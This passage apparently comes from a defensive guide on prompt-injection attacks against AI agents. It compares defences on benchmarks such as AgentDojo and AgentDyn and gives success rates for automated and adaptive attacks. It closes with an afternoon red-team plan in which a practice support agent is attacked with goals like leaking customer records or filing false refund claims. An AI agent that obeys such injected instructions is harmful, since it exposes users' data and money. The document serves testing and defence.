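Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign permissions when there were many tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. The result depended on the model, since Progent completed 25.0% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard and Protect AI's model couldn't distinguish the helpful instructions from the hostile ones.

These attack success rates come from a static attack, so they measure how defences cope with realistic work, not with a persistent attacker. Meta SecAlign shows why both tests are necessary. It had the best balance on AgentDyn, with a clean utility of 55.0% and an attack success rate of 9.0%, but Nasr and colleagues beat it 96% of the time on AgentDojo with adaptive attacks.

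Automated attacks carry over to AgentDyn's longer tasks. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 21.4% to 36.6% against DataFilter. It fell from 15.2% to 12.7% against Progent, but the agent completed only 6.7% of ordinary tasks with that defence. With ROPE, attack success was held to 2.9% and the agent completed 43.3% of ordinary tasks, somewhat more than in the ROPE designers' first test and close to the 46.7% it completed undefended.

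*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares two ways of automating attacks on undefended AgentDojo agents. One adjusts individual tokens using the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. The other has a language model write readable attacks, test them and develop the most promising ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the readable attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the token-level attacks.

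An attacker can't inspect the weights of a commercial model, but could develop a token-level attack on an open model and try it on others. Such attacks mostly failed to transfer. Those developed on Qwen3-4B succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Being able to test on the actual target therefore helps an attacker a lot.

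The success rate also depends on which model writes the attacks. When GPT-5 wrote general-purpose attacks against a GPT-5 agent, 4.7% succeeded, compared with only 0.4% when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them. A lab that generates its attacks with a weak model could easily overestimate its defences.

### One try, ten tries, a hundred tries

Attack success rates usually describe a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which give the share of attacks that succeed within a certain number of tries. If every try had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

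1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Tries | Reported success | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The reported figures rise more slowly, which suggests that some targets are much harder than others. If each try had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the success rate would be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would also fit three numbers, and repeated tries might fail together because they are similar, but the 4.7% average clearly doesn't describe every target.

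In the GPT-5 results in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, attacks tailored to one task and general-purpose attacks had nearly equal average success rates, at 4.5% and 4.7%. But over four separate searches, the general-purpose attacks succeeded at least once against 30% of the pairs of user task and attacker's goal, roughly twice the share for the tailored attacks (about 14%).

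A test should report how many tasks the attacker broke at least once, as well as the average attack success rate. An engineer can examine those tasks and add a rule for them, which is more useful than knowing only that one attack in twenty succeeds.

Limiting the number of tries an attacker gets also helps. A program could stop reading a source after blocking an attack from it. This works less well against a public web page, because each agent that reads the page gives the attacker another try. If 1,000 agents with a 4.7% failure rate read the same hostile page, about 47 of them would obey it on average.

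### Models that resist without help

Some models now ignore most injections even with no added defence. In AutoDojo's tests, the static attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of the 389 cases and the adaptive attack in 1.8%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the rates were 6.9% and 8.7%. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, Anthropic's latest models were also far more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol.

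A defence may not be worth adding to a model that already resists attacks. DRIFT cut Claude Haiku 4.5's clean utility from 70.2% to 45.6%, while adaptive attack success fell only from 1.8% to 1.5%. On that evidence, DRIFT removed a third of the agent's useful work and prevented one attack in 389. A recipient list reduces utility much less and limits the damage from attacks nobody has thought of yet, so it is still worthwhile on a resistant model.

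Low attack success rates also make testing harder. Shavit's 20 live runs on GPT-5.2 produced no successful attack, but a model that fails one time in ten would produce the same result about 12% of the time. Even at the 0.09% rate that Trajectory Labs found for Anthropic's latest models, a thousand tries would give a 59% chance of at least one success, if each try were independent and the attacker learned nothing from failure.

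After changing the model, the engineer should search for new attacks as well as rerun the old ones, because attacks that worked on the old model may fail on the new one for reasons unrelated to the defence.

### A test for one afternoon

A small team can run a useful version of these tests on its own practice agent in about four hours. The tools should be stubs and the data should be fake. The example here is the support agent.

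1. **Prepare the cases (40 minutes).** Write twelve ordinary requests that all lead the agent to read the same customer review, and make at least four of them vague. Choose three goals for the attacker: mailing a customer record to an outsider, putting a customer's name in a web address, and sending billing a false refund claim. The recipient list permits the third, so it tests what happens when an attack needs no forbidden call. Write a check in code for each goal.
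2. **Measure ordinary work (20 minutes).** Run each request three times with the defences off and three times with them on, using a harmless review.
3. **Run a static attack (20 minutes).** Put a known injection for each goal in the review and run all twelve requests, with the defences off and then on. If nothing succeeds with the defences off, find a better attack before going on.
4. **Adapt the attack (80 minutes).** For each goal, a person or a language model rewrites the injection after learning only how many of the twelve runs succeeded. Do this for six rounds with the defences on, and keep every version and its score.
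5. **Let a colleague try (30 minutes).** Give someone who didn't build the defences the full policy and ask them to beat it. They should look for harm that permitted calls can do and for ways to mislead whoever approves calls.
6. **Retest the best attacks (20 minutes).** Take the most successful text for each goal, including the static ones, and run it five more times on every request with the defences on. Then run it once on every request with the defences off.
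7. **Write up the results (30 minutes).**

Apart from the colleague's attempts, this takes 576 runs. At a minute each, with ten running at once, they finish in about an hour.

Step 6 needs fresh runs because the best score out of several is partly luck. Running the same texts with the defences off gives the comparison that LaunchSafe's test lacked. If a text fails both with and without the defences, the attack was weak, and its failure is not evidence that the defences work.

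Code, rather than a language model, should decide whether an attack succeeded. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, a language model judged attacks on GPT-5 from the agent's first response, and only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had succeeded. A language model used to write attacks may refuse to do so. The team should record a refusal as a missing attempt, because counting it as a blocked attack would make the defence look better than it is.

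The write-up needs these figures:

- the attack success rate for the static and adaptive attacks, with the defences on and off
- how many of the 36 pairs of request and goal the attacker broke at least once
- the success rate for vague requests on their own
- clean utility with the defences on and off
- how often the agent asked for human approval, and which check stopped each failed attack
- the models that ran the agent and wrote the attacks, and the number of rounds

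If no attack succeeds in the 180 defended runs in step 6, the true success rate for those texts could still be as high as about 1.7%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs. Six rounds might also have missed a more effective text.

When an attack succeeds, the team adds the missing check and includes the attack in its automated tests. It then repeats steps 2 to 6, because the new check may block ordinary work or stop only that wording of the attack.
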